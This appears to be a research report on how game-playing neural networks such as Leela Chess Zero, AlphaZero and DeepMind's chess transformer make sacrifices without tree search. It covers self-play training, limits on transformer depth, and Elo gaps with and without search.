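# Sacrifice and delayed payoff in game-playing networks that do not search

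## What it means to sacrifice and to wait without search

The strongest chess programs combine a way of judging positions with a search through future moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, used a neural network to judge positions. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source project, rebuilt that method for chess and still develops it. Users can switch off Leela's search and let the network choose moves alone. It still plays strong chess, and sometimes gives up a knight or a queen for a payoff that comes only several moves later. A person usually works out the moves in between before making such a sacrifice, but the network makes it without trying any moves, at least none that an observer can see.

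### The network and the search around it

A *policy network* takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. A *value network* predicts the game's result from the position; Leela's gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In AlphaZero and Leela, one network produces both outputs, which share most of its layers. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers.

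*Tree search* happens outside the network. AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the loop. The program stores a tree of positions, with the current one at the root and the legal moves as branches. In each round it walks down from the root until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, runs the network there, and carries the value back up the path. At every fork on the way down it follows the move with the highest score:

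Q + c × P × √N_parent / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move so far. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N counts the earlier visits to it, N_parent counts the visits to the position before it, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. After a certain number of rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the same roles in Leela, where the policy provides the initial guesses about which moves to explore, the value scores the positions the search reaches, and the visit count determines which move is played.

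So the move the policy rates highest may not be the one played. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes the search as a challenge to the network's first impression: a promising move may allow a strong reply, and a less obvious one may lead to better positions. Many sacrifices are less obvious moves of this kind.

### A knight given away on g6

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the whole problem. Black's king is in the corner on h8, and White's queen covers g8, the square next to it. White moves a knight to g6 with check, and Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn from h7. That capture moves the pawn off the h-file, the king's column, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

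Beginners learn to count material using rough values: a pawn is worth one, a knight or bishop three, a rook five, and a queen nine. The knight move leaves this count unchanged, but Black's reply puts White three points down, so the move looks like a mistake. A player who stops counting there would reject it, as would one who follows the simpler rule "do not put a knight where a pawn can take it". The rook move then ends the game, so the count no longer matters. In this report, a *sacrifice* is a move, or a short series of moves, that leaves the player with less material than before, for the sake of a later gain.

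A tree search finds the mate even if the policy gives the first move a low probability. Suppose that c is 1.5, that the policy gives some safe move a probability of 0.6 and the knight move only 0.05, and that the safe move's average value settles at 0.1 on a scale from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). AlphaZero starts every unvisited move at 0, the value of a draw. If we ignore all other moves, the first seventeen visits go to the safe move. By then its score has fallen to 0.306 and the knight move's has risen to 0.309, so the eighteenth visit goes to the knight move. With a few more visits down that branch, the search can reach the mate, whose value of 1 comes from the rules of chess and needs no network. Without search, the knight move's probability stays at 0.05.

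Chess players count moves in two ways, which often causes confusion. A *ply* is one move by one player. Jenner and colleagues use "move" to mean a ply, so their "third move" is White's second, the rook to h4. "Mate in N" counts only the moves of the side that gives mate, so the g6 example is a mate in two and ends on the third ply. A mate in four ends on the seventh.

### What counts as no search

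Strictly, *searchless play* means that the program runs the policy network once on the current position and plays the move with the highest probability. Leela Chess Zero's *Overview* lists an engine setting for this, "policyhead", and another, "valuehead", which evaluates every position one move away and plays the move that leads to the best position.

The literature often calls both policy agents and value agents searchless. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) builds one agent of each type from the same network and describes both as searchless, though the policy agent needs one evaluation per turn and the value agent needs one for each legal move, of which the paper assumes about twenty. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), which compares the Leela team's networks with DeepMind's, describes a test of the value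 network as "without search". *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists the value networks of AlphaZero and Leela as using no search. Its own main agent differs slightly. It feeds the network the current position together with one candidate move, and repeats this for every legal move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) counts even a fixed, shallow beam procedure, which follows a handful of lines for a set distance, among the methods that almost eliminate search.

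The value method is better called *one-ply value play*, because the program looks one ply ahead. In the g6 example, the program plays the knight to g6 and gives the network the resulting board, where mate is two plies away instead of three. The network still has to recognise that Black is lost, but it no longer has to find the knight move. This gives the network substantial help in a test of its own foresight.

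"No search" also applies only during play. Leela's policy network learned by imitating the visit counts of earlier searches, so producing its weights took a great deal of search.

### Three ways to find the move in one pass

Suppose a policy network gives the knight move its highest probability without using search. At least three different computations could have produced that probability.

The sacrifice could come from stored judgement. From millions of training positions, the network may have learned a general rule that a cornered king is usually lost when a file opens beside it and a queen and rook are ready to attack. It would then give a high probability to moves that lead towards such positions, without needing to represent a rook on h4.

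The network could be recognising the move itself. Its weights may link "knight to g6" to a configuration with the king on h8, a pawn on h7, g8 covered, and a rook or queen able to reach the h-file. Strong human players know this pattern and would play the move in a fast game almost without thinking. Jenner and colleagues give the similar example of a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, which a network could learn to favour purely from its geometry. Stored judgement and pattern recognition are both *heuristics*, rules for judging a position by its present features without working out what follows.

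The knight move could instead come from *look-ahead*, in which the network represents the later move, rook to h4, somewhere in the forward pass, and that representation raises the probability of the knight move. In AXRP's *38.3* (2024), a podcast interview, Erik Jenner says his team hoped to find a clear search tree inside the network but settled for a broader definition, that the model represents moves it is likely to make and uses them to choose the present one. Under this definition, the computation may work back from an attractive mate or forward from candidate moves. The network also does not have to compare several lines, and Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for that.

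Patterns and calculations are harder to separate than these descriptions suggest. A black knight on g2 would guard h4, so the sacrifice would fail. A black bishop on d2 could drop back to h6 and block the check. With enough such cases in training, a network can learn each as another condition on the pattern. A network that calculates would instead derive them from general knowledge of how knights and bishops move, even for blockers that never appeared in training. But patterns also generalise. A rule for these exact squares may extend to the mirror image on the other side of the board, then to rook mates on any file, then to mates by other pieces. At some point it becomes hard to say how the rule differs from a calculation. It seems easier to answer how general the mechanism is than whether to call it a pattern or a calculation.

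Behaviour alone rarely shows which of the three computations a network is using, since all three rank the same move first. A correct first move may also be partly luck, if the move looks natural for other reasons. Harder puzzles help a little. Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle in which a tiny network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the solver needed. This removes puzzles that easy patterns can solve, but harder patterns could still solve the rest, because the network under study has 109 million parameters, and a bigger network has room for more patterns as well as more calculation. Playing strength is at best weak evidence of looking ahead. Jenner points out in the interview that people and hand-written programs of similar strength look ahead a lot, but neither has a memory shaped by so many positions.

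A cleaner behavioural test would exclude one tactical motif from the training data and check whether the network still finds it. This requires control over training, which someone who downloads a finished network does not have. Researchers have therefore mostly examined the network's internals, altering or reading out parts of its state to see whether they represent future moves.

### Forcing and positional sacrifices

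The g6 sacrifice is *forcing* because Black has only one reply. The reward comes two plies later and is easy to check. The chess master Rudolf Spielmann called such sacrifices "sham" because the player can calculate a short line that regains the material or gives mate.

He called the other type "real", and *positional* sacrifices are the clearest examples. Mikhail Tal, playing Black against Boris Spassky in Moscow in 1971, gave up a pawn on his fourteenth move. In return he got a half-open file and a diagonal for his pieces, a secure square for a knight on d5, and a weak white pawn on d3 to attack. No line of play regained the pawn, and the game ended in a draw. Many quiet moves are similar but give up no material. They gain nothing at once and improve the chances over the next twenty moves.

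Forcing and positional sacrifices pose different problems for a network without search. A forcing sacrifice has an end point, so a computation that reaches it can justify the first move, and a single changed detail can make the sacrifice fail. A positional sacrifice has no end point within reach. Even a full tree search would stop long before the compensation became something it could count, and would have to rely on the value network's evaluation of the positions it had reached. Stored judgement is therefore the natural explanation for a positional sacrifice, and playing one well is little evidence of look-ahead. Forcing sacrifices are a better test of look-ahead, though a good result on them is little evidence of how well the network handles long-term play.

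### No plan carries over between moves

A policy network takes in a position, outputs move probabilities, and keeps no memory from one turn to the next. After the knight has gone to g6 and the pawn has taken it, the program presents the new position as a fresh input, and the network has to find the rook move from that input alone. If it fails, White has lost a knight without compensation.

Leela's usual input does include the seven preceding positions as well as the current one. These record only where the pieces stood, so they contain nothing the network computed at the time. They also seem to matter little for strength. Jenner and colleagues retrained their copy of Leela to work without the earlier positions, and it matched the original both on puzzles and in direct games. This is because the best move depends on the current board alone, apart from details such as castling rights and repeated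 positions. However, Monroe and colleagues found that their model for predicting human moves improved substantially when it received the seven previous positions. They suggest that people form plans, which can be inferred from their earlier moves.

To complete a long combination, this kind of network must therefore find the line again at every turn, though from outside it may look like it is carrying out a plan. If it had a 90% chance of finding each of four required moves, independently of the others, it would complete the line about 66% of the time. Real chances are not independent, and the later moves are usually easier because the payoff is closer. The rook move on h4, for example, is mate in one.

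### Ratings and puzzles

Most of the evidence comes as ratings or puzzle scores. On the *Elo* scale, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. For a difference d, the stronger player's expected share of the points is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or 64% for a rating lead of 100, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400. Monroe and colleagues put human ratings at roughly 500 for weak players and 3000 for the strongest.

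Ratings are meaningful only within one pool of players. Miłosz and colleagues point to the agent of Ruoss and colleagues, which was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a free chess website, but 2299 in a tournament among engines. A claim that a network has reached "grandmaster level" therefore depends heavily on its opponents.

Lichess also publishes a large database of puzzles, which software extracts from human games. In each starting position, one side has an advantage and only one move keeps it. The entry lists the *principal variation*, the best line for both sides. Lichess estimates each puzzle's rating from how often people solve it, and ratings in the set that Ruoss and colleagues used range from 399 to 2867. The rating measures how hard people find a puzzle rather than its depth, so a long mate along familiar lines can rate below a short one that starts with a strange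 move.

Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the network finds every move of the solution, while others also accept a different move that mates. Under either rule, the network is given each position separately, after the opponent's reply has been played. In a mate in four, the network therefore chooses a move in four separate positions, and only in the first is the mate seven plies away.

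## How training can put foresight into the weights, and its limits

Leela's policy network can play without search, but it learned from search. During training, a tree search improves on the network's own choice of moves, and the network then learns to make the improved choice directly. Repeating this can train the weights to account for quite distant consequences of a move.

### The self-play loop

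Two research groups published the method in 2017. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it *expert iteration* and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. At DeepMind, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used it to build AlphaGo Zero, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended it to chess and shogi as AlphaZero. AlphaZero's loop starts from random weights and has four steps:

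1. The program plays games against itself. In each position s it runs a tree search guided by the current network and turns the visit counts into probabilities π, so that a move with 60% of the visits gets 0.6. It chooses its move from these probabilities.
2. The rules give the finished game a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program stores s, π and z for every position, with z from the viewpoint of the player to move.
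3. The program adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error, the *loss*, on the stored positions.
4. The updated network guides the searches in the next games.

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value output v with the result. The second, the *cross-entropy*, sums over all moves a and is smallest when the policy's probabilities p(a) match the search's. The last term discourages large weights θ. Its constant c is unrelated to the exploration constant in the search formula.

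We can return to the knight sacrifice on g6 and assume that White has only one other move. The policy gives the knight move a probability of 0.05, but the search finds the mate and spends 90% of its visits on that move. The cross-entropy between the search's visit distribution and the policy is then about 2.70. If training raises the knight move's probability to 0.9, the cross-entropy falls to 0.33, the lowest possible value for this visit distribution.

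The policy output learns from only one number per legal move. This training target leaves out the rest of the search tree, including the expected replies, the rejected lines and the mate itself. Anthony and colleagues note that the result of a search fits in well under a kilobyte. Training therefore rewards the network for choosing the knight move, however it computes that choice, but does not directly reward it for representing the rook move that follows.

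Anthony and colleagues tested both halves of the loop on a 9-by-9 Hex board. They first trained networks to imitate a plain Monte Carlo search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. A network that copied the full distribution of visits was about 50 Elo stronger than one that copied only the most-visited move, although both predicted the search's move about equally well. With more data, the stronger network gained another 120 Elo and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. When this network guided the search, the guided version beat the plain one in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. The plain search was fairly weak because it evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, and a strong search is harder for a network to match.

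Copying the visits may also help with sacrifices. A sacrifice that received 30% of the visits, but fewer than another move, has a target of 0.3 instead of 0, so the next search is more likely to examine it.

Most of the computation goes into the search used to generate games. For *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 16 of a newer type to train the networks. Monroe and colleagues avoided this computation by training a new Leela network on stored games from an earlier run. The new network became stronger than the one that had played those games, which is possible because it was learning to copy the combined output of the old network and its search.

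### A sacrifice that pays off twelve plies later

A made-up example shows how a short search can teach a network to make a sacrifice whose gain lies beyond the search's depth. In it, the sacrifice forces a decisive gain twelve plies later. The search looks exactly four plies ahead and then takes a score from the value network. At first the value network only counts material, so it scores the line correctly only once the gain is on the board. For simplicity, the example assumes that the value network trains on the search's own scores and learns them perfectly.

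In the first round, a search that starts four plies or fewer before the payoff reaches it and returns a winning score. A search from further back stops while the player is still behind in material and returns a losing score. After training, the network scores positions in the last four plies of the line as won without searching. In the second round, a search from eight plies before the payoff stops at one of these positions, so it also returns a winning score. In the third round, a search from the starting position, where the player must decide whether to sacrifice, also stops at a position that the network now scores as won. The search therefore gives most of its visits to the sacrifice, and the policy learns to play it.

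| Round | Distance to payoff of newly solved positions | Network's reach without search after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 plies | 4 plies |
| 2 | 5–8 plies | 8 plies |
| 3 | 9–12 plies | 12 plies |

After n rounds, the network alone covers 4n plies, and the network with its search covers 4n + 4. After three rounds, the network alone covers twelve plies without ever needing to compute that far ahead, because in each round it only has to learn which positions are good, and stored judgement is enough for that. A network can therefore make a sacrifice whose payoff lies well beyond the depth of any search it learned from, without representing the moves in between.

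The example assumes perfect learning, but real learning always has errors, and they build up from one round to the next. It also assumes that the positions after the sacrifice occur in training. In the first two rounds the search rejects the sacrifice, so the program rarely reaches those positions by playing it. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities so that it explores even moves it rates poorly. Similar positions can also arise in other games.

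### Learning from the final result

AlphaZero's value network learns from the result of the game instead of from search scores. If the program plays the sacrifice and wins, every position in that game with the winning side to move gets the label 1, including the one before the sacrifice. That position's label therefore reflects a payoff twelve plies later after a single round of training, and the same would be true if the payoff came sixty plies later.

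But the result also depends on how well the program plays afterwards. In the example, it must find five more moves after the sacrifice. Suppose an early version has a 50% chance of finding each one and loses if it misses any. It wins about 3% of these games, for an average result of −0.94. The value network correctly learns that the sacrifice is bad for a player of this strength. With a 90% chance per move, the program wins 59% and the average rises to +0.18. The later moves probably improve first, because a search can reach the payoff from there. So training on final results removes the fixed four-ply step, but the network may still learn long combinations roughly from the end backwards.

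Training on final results matters most for positional sacrifices, where no search reaches a measurable gain. If players who gave up a pawn in a certain type of position scored 55% on average, the value network can learn that from their results. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero gave up pieces for long-term strategic advantage in several games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. They take this as a sign that its evaluation is more fluid and depends more on context than the rules of earlier programs. AlphaZero was searching in those games, so they are only indirect evidence about the network.

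AlphaGo Zero's progress during training loosely fits this account. Silver and colleagues found that after three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By nineteen hours it showed a basic grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive. It understood ladders, which are forced chases that can run across the whole board, only much later, and this surprised the team. People learn ladders early because they can follow the chase one step at a time. A network has to judge it in one pass, which may explain the delay, though this is a single observation.

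### Copying a fixed engine

Training a network to reproduce the output of a stronger, slower system is called *distillation*. The self-play loop distils a search that keeps improving, whereas Ruoss and colleagues distilled once, from Stockfish 16's search, which was already strong. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish score each legal move, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained a network to predict the resulting 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken about 8,864 days to produce without parallel computing.

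If Stockfish can search the whole twelve-ply sacrifice in 50 milliseconds, the network gets the correct score immediately, without intermediate rounds of training. But if the payoff lies beyond Stockfish's reach, the label is wrong and no later round corrects it. Ruoss and colleagues therefore think a network trained this way is unlikely to significantly outperform its teacher. Self-play has no such ceiling because the teacher improves along with the network.

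The labels also omit how long a win takes. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these to a 100% chance of winning. Their network is therefore not trained to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five, or a mating sacrifice to a quiet move that also mates eventually. In one game, their smallest network had a mate in three but played a knight check that led to mate in five. The network keeps no plan between moves, so it may switch to another winning line on the next turn, and each extra move adds a small risk of a mistake. To address this, they let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network rated all of them above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this. AlphaZero's game results also omit how long a win takes, since a quick win and a slow one both count as 1.

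### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Both kinds of training can succeed only if the network can represent what the search finds. Recent Leela networks and the one that Ruoss and colleagues trained are *transformers*, which process all parts of the input in parallel in each layer and let them exchange information. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another, whereas a search can run for longer.

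*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called uniform TC⁰, provided the precision of their internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which check whether the number of ones among their inputs is above or below some limit. "Uniform" means that a single program with little memory can write out the circuit for every input size.

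Chess on an n by n board is outside TC⁰. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether a player can force a win is EXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. A computer can solve every problem in TC⁰ in polynomial time, but EXPTIME-complete problems provably take longer, so no transformer of this kind can judge every position correctly at every board size.

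A limit on judging positions does not automatically apply to playing, because a network might always choose the right move without being able to tell who is winning. But if such a network existed, a computer could find out who wins by letting it play both sides. The game might last exponentially many moves, but the computer would only need to store the current position and a move counter, so polynomial memory would be enough. That would place n-by-n chess in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Most theorists believe that EXPTIME-complete problems, which include n-by-n chess, lie outside PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such network can play perfectly at every board size.

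The argument applies equally to networks without search, to AlphaZero with any search budget that grows polynomially with the size of the board, and to any other program with the same kind of time limit.

Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with board size, so they also cannot rule out perfect play on the ordinary 64-square board. Chess on that board has about 10⁴⁷ positions, by the figure in *Learning to Play* (2026), and a table with the best move for each would play perfectly in one step. Nobody could build the table, but it could exist in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same reservation about their own theorem, noting that a transformer may easily solve small cases of a problem it cannot solve in general. The practical question is how well some 100 million weights can approximate the table. With about 10³⁹ positions per weight, the network has to exploit regularities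 in chess, and the theory does not show how close to perfect play these can bring it.

Weights could hold a great deal of foresight. Fraenkel has argued that a huge number of possible moves does not by itself make a game hard. His example is nim, in which players take counters from heaps and whoever takes the last one wins. Even moderately sized games of nim have more possible moves than chess. Yet a player in a winning position only has to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. With this rule, the player needs no look-ahead, however long the game lasts. Fraenkel raises the possibility that chess also has an easy strategy that nobody has found.

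On inputs of limited size, a network can follow long paths with relatively few layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies how a network can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. The network can do this by doubling. It finds all pairs of points that are two links apart, joins these into connections of four links, then eight, and so on. In the paper's construction, 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. These figures imply two layers per doubling plus about eighteen layers of overhead. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has only 15 layers, so the construction gives no guarantee for it, though a trained network might need fewer layers. Doubling works because two paths that meet always form a longer path. In chess, a line of play must also work against every reply by the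 opponent, and theorists know of no comparable shortcut for checking that.

Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small chess network while keeping its total number of weights fixed. It solved fewer puzzles with 4 layers than with 2, then 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If each layer added a step of search, we might expect the 32-layer version to do best. But the deeper versions were also narrower, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the extra layers.

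A policy network also cannot write down an intermediate position and return to it. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) treats short outputs as a separate limit from fixed depth and describes how much more transformers can compute when they write out long intermediate steps. Recurrent networks can also compute for longer by running the same layers repeatedly.

### A large collection of heuristics

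Even if some setting of the weights would perform look-ahead, training might not find it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls relating the formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. The main alternative hypothesis to learned look-ahead is that training fills the network with a very large number of narrow heuristics, which together pick good moves without looking ahead. Training seems to favour heuristics at first, because each new one reduces the loss immediately, while a look-ahead mechanism helps only once its parts work together.

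The best-known evidence comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), in which Nikankin and colleagues traced how several language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fit. Together these heuristics accounted for most of the models' accuracy, and the researchers found neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. The models learned heuristics even for addition, which has a short, well-known algorithm, so heuristics seem at least as likely in chess, where nobody knows a short algorithm.

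Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves and found that its internal state contained the position on the board. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, then found that such a network worked out the position using many separate heuristics, each covering a small part of the board. A chess network that represents a future move could also be computing it with heuristics.

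Ruoss and colleagues argue that their results point to more than "mere" pattern recognition, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. This rules out a memorised table, but it is weak evidence for anything like search, because heuristics also work on new positions. A network can also use both heuristics and look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute Leela's look-ahead and its general preferences for safe moves to the same training, and question whether such training can make a network reliably favour the answer from look-ahead when the two conflict.

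Transformers can learn to search on simpler problems under the right conditions. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. With a suitable mix of training examples, the networks learned a search procedure that computed, for each point, the set of points reachable from it. Each layer enlarged these sets, so the reach grew exponentially with the number of layers. The networks had more trouble learning the task on larger graphs, and adding parameters did not solve this. The choice of training examples was crucial, and self-play does not select positions to teach search. Positions where every easy heuristic fails are presumably a small share of Leela's games, so if its network did learn to look ahead, it had relatively few examples that required it.

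## Playing strength when the tree search is removed

It is easy to measure how well a network plays without search by having it play its top move in every position and recording its results. This works whether the network has learned heuristics or look-ahead. Strong chess networks lose several hundred Elo points without search, and in Go the loss can exceed two thousand.

### Go networks

Silver and colleagues entered their final AlphaGo Zero network in a tournament twice, once with tree search and five seconds per move and once without search. The full program reached 5,185 Elo and the bare network 3,055. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points gives the weaker side about one win in 200,000 games. That rate is too low to check by playing, so it is best read as meaning that the bare network would practically never win.

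The bare network was still strong. It rated 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and that searched on 176 graphics processors in this tournament. With that gap, the bare network should win about 37% of their games.

KataGo, a later open-source program, is also much weaker without search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo's then-latest network, without search, would rate about 2738 on goratings.org, which rates professional players. That is the level of a weak professional. Eight rounds of search per move raise the estimate to 3063, which would make it one of the world's top 500 players. Beyond 128 rounds it is superhuman, and with 512 it reaches about 4500, over 600 points above the best human.

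The ratings with search are less certain than the first figure, 2738. The paper takes rating differences from games among KataGo networks and adds them to 2738, assuming that Elo differences carry over from one set of opponents to another. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) also starts from 2738 to estimate the strength of KataGo networks with extra training against hostile opponents. It rates two of them at about 3951 and 3967 with only 64 visits per move, slightly above 3877, the highest rating any human had reached on the site. An error in the 2738 figure would shift all these estimates.

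### Chess networks with and without search

The most useful comparison for chess is a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, in which every pair of agents played 400 games from standard openings. The agents were three versions of AlphaZero, three versions of Leela, and one version of DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer.

| Network | Policy alone | One evaluation per legal move | 400 rounds of search |
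|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela (T82) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's 270M transformer | – | 2299 | – |

Without search, Leela drops 566 Elo points and would score about 4% against the version with search. AlphaZero drops 693 and would score about 2%. But Leela's policy alone is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, so the better network added nearly as much strength as 400 rounds of search. Leela's policy alone should score about 25% against AlphaZero with search.

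One-ply value play recovers 126 points of Leela's 566-point gap and 215 of AlphaZero's 693-point gap. Leela Chess Zero's rule of thumb, derived from puzzles, is about 150 points. The rest of the gap comes from tree search, which looks further ahead and also averages many evaluations, evening out the network's errors on single positions. The tournament cannot separate these two effects.

The size of the gap also depends on the opponents. When the same Leela agents played other people's bots on Lichess, the policy alone reached 2224 and the searching version 2620. That 396-point gap implies an expected score of 9% for the policy against the searching version, up from 4%.

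Sources disagree about T82's architecture. Ruoss and colleagues call it a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks, but note that no description of its architecture was available when they wrote. Sandmann and colleagues, who analysed a T82 network, describe a transformer with 15 layers and 768 numbers per square. The dimensions match, so the convolutional label is probably a mistake. Jenner and colleagues studied the same transformer. If it is the one in the tournament, the network whose internals researchers know best plays at roughly 2292 on this scale.

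### The first hundred rounds matter most

Four hundred rounds is a small search for a chess engine. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* tested one network with a much wider range of search amounts. The network is small, with 6.3 million parameters, and learned from self-play in two and a half days on eight graphics cards. It played against versions of Stockfish 13 limited to a fixed amount of search.

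| Rounds of search per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Half of the total gain of 1,593 points comes from the first hundred rounds of search. A chess position has roughly thirty legal moves, so a hundred rounds cannot cover every move and every reply. Much of the bare policy's weakness therefore seems to come from missing short tactics, such as the capture of an undefended piece. This is only suggestive, because the search is selective and can use most of its hundred rounds to follow one forcing line deeply.

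The ratings are rough because each is based on 100 games. Against a slightly stronger opponent, the bare policy was rated 1,717 instead of 1,658. Even so, it is clear that no single number expresses how much strength search adds, because that depends on the amount of search and on how strong the network is without it.

### Stronger networks since 2024

The policy of Leela (Lc0) improved considerably when the project moved from convolutional networks to transformers. Lc0's February 2024 post *Transformer Progress* explains that a convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1. A transformer can pass it in one layer, and the team added a component that adjusts the connections between squares according to the position.

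The policy of BT4, the largest of the new networks, is 270 Elo stronger than that of the best convolutional network, and each evaluation takes about 40% less computation. More than half of that gain, 147 points, came between the second and fourth transformer versions. These versions all had 15 layers, so added layers cannot explain those 147 points. The later versions may instead use their layers better, whether to judge positions or to look ahead.

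Monroe and colleagues tested a network called Leela-CF, which is the same size as BT4 and needs the same amount of computation. Each pair of agents played 200 games, and the researchers fixed the rating of DeepMind's 270M transformer at its earlier value of 2299.

| Agent | Elo | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy alone | 2374 ± 37 | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, one-ply value play | 2466 ± 36 | 152 |
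| DeepMind's 270M transformer | 2299 ± 36 | 427 |
| Leela-CNN (convolutional), policy alone | 2096 ± 40 | 12.5 |
| Leela-CNN, one-ply value play | 2168 ± 36 | 249 |

Leela-CF's policy is 75 Elo points ahead of DeepMind's transformer and uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation. The lead is modest, equal to an expected score of 61%, and the two error ranges almost touch. Leela-CF's policy is also 278 points ahead of Leela-CNN's, which is close to Lc0's own figure of 270.

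That lead shrinks when both networks use search. In 2,000 games between full versions of Leela, replacing the convolutional network with Leela-CF added a little over 100 Elo. Search presumably already corrects many of the mistakes that the better network avoids. A gain in the bare policy's strength therefore does not fully carry over to the engine, so strength with and without search must be measured separately.

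*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes ratings of 3444 for Leela and 3652 for Stockfish, both complete engines, from the Computer Chess Rating Lists of April 2026. These ratings come from a different pool than Leela-CF's 2374, so the difference would not show how much strength search adds.

No network that chooses a move in one pass seems clearly stronger than Leela's released Chessformer. Miłosz and colleagues still treated it as the strongest in August 2026, and their own retrained version plays at about the same level or slightly above it. In October, Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, tested many public chess models against Stockfish weakened to a rating of 2000. He tested DeepMind's transformers but not Leela, because its engine kept crashing on his machines. DeepMind's 9M-parameter version reached a rating of 2403, the 136M version 2584, and the 270M version 2505.

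In DeepMind's tournament, the 270M version was the strongest of the three. The reversal makes sense when the ratings are converted back into scores. Against an opponent rated 2000, a rating of 2584 means scoring 96.7% and a rating of 2505 means scoring 94.8%, a difference of about 19 points in 1,000 games. A test against such a weak opponent mostly measures how rarely an agent fails to win a game it should win.

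Badanin's matches give stronger evidence that ratings from a single opponent can be misleading. Otter, a network that imitates human players, reached 2021 against the weakened Stockfish, and one of his own networks reached 1890. From these ratings, the Elo formula predicts that his network would score 32% against Otter, but it scored 56%.

### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

Ruoss and colleagues call their 270M-parameter transformer grandmaster-level because it reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans. Against bots on the same site, it reached only 2299. The two ratings belong to the same agent, so they can't be on the same scale, where a 596-point gap would mean an expected score of 97% for the higher-rated player.

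The team offers three explanations. First, the agent sometimes has trouble finishing a won game, which matters more against bots because they play on in lost positions where people tend to resign. Second, human and bot ratings may not be comparable, because most people on Lichess rarely play bots. Third, the agent occasionally makes tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do. The third explanation matters most here, because a player that does not calculate would be expected to miss tactics. That explanation rests on a chess master's informal review of some games.

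Critics doubted the grandmaster label soon after the first version of the paper appeared. The title requires a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE ratings for players of the same strength. People also play a bot on Lichess only if they choose to challenge it, so its opponents are not a normal sample. The DeepMind team replied that the agent had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of its 365 games against people, who ranged from beginners to grandmasters. The 6–0 result is fairly good evidence for blitz, since an equal opponent would have only a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six games, ignoring draws.

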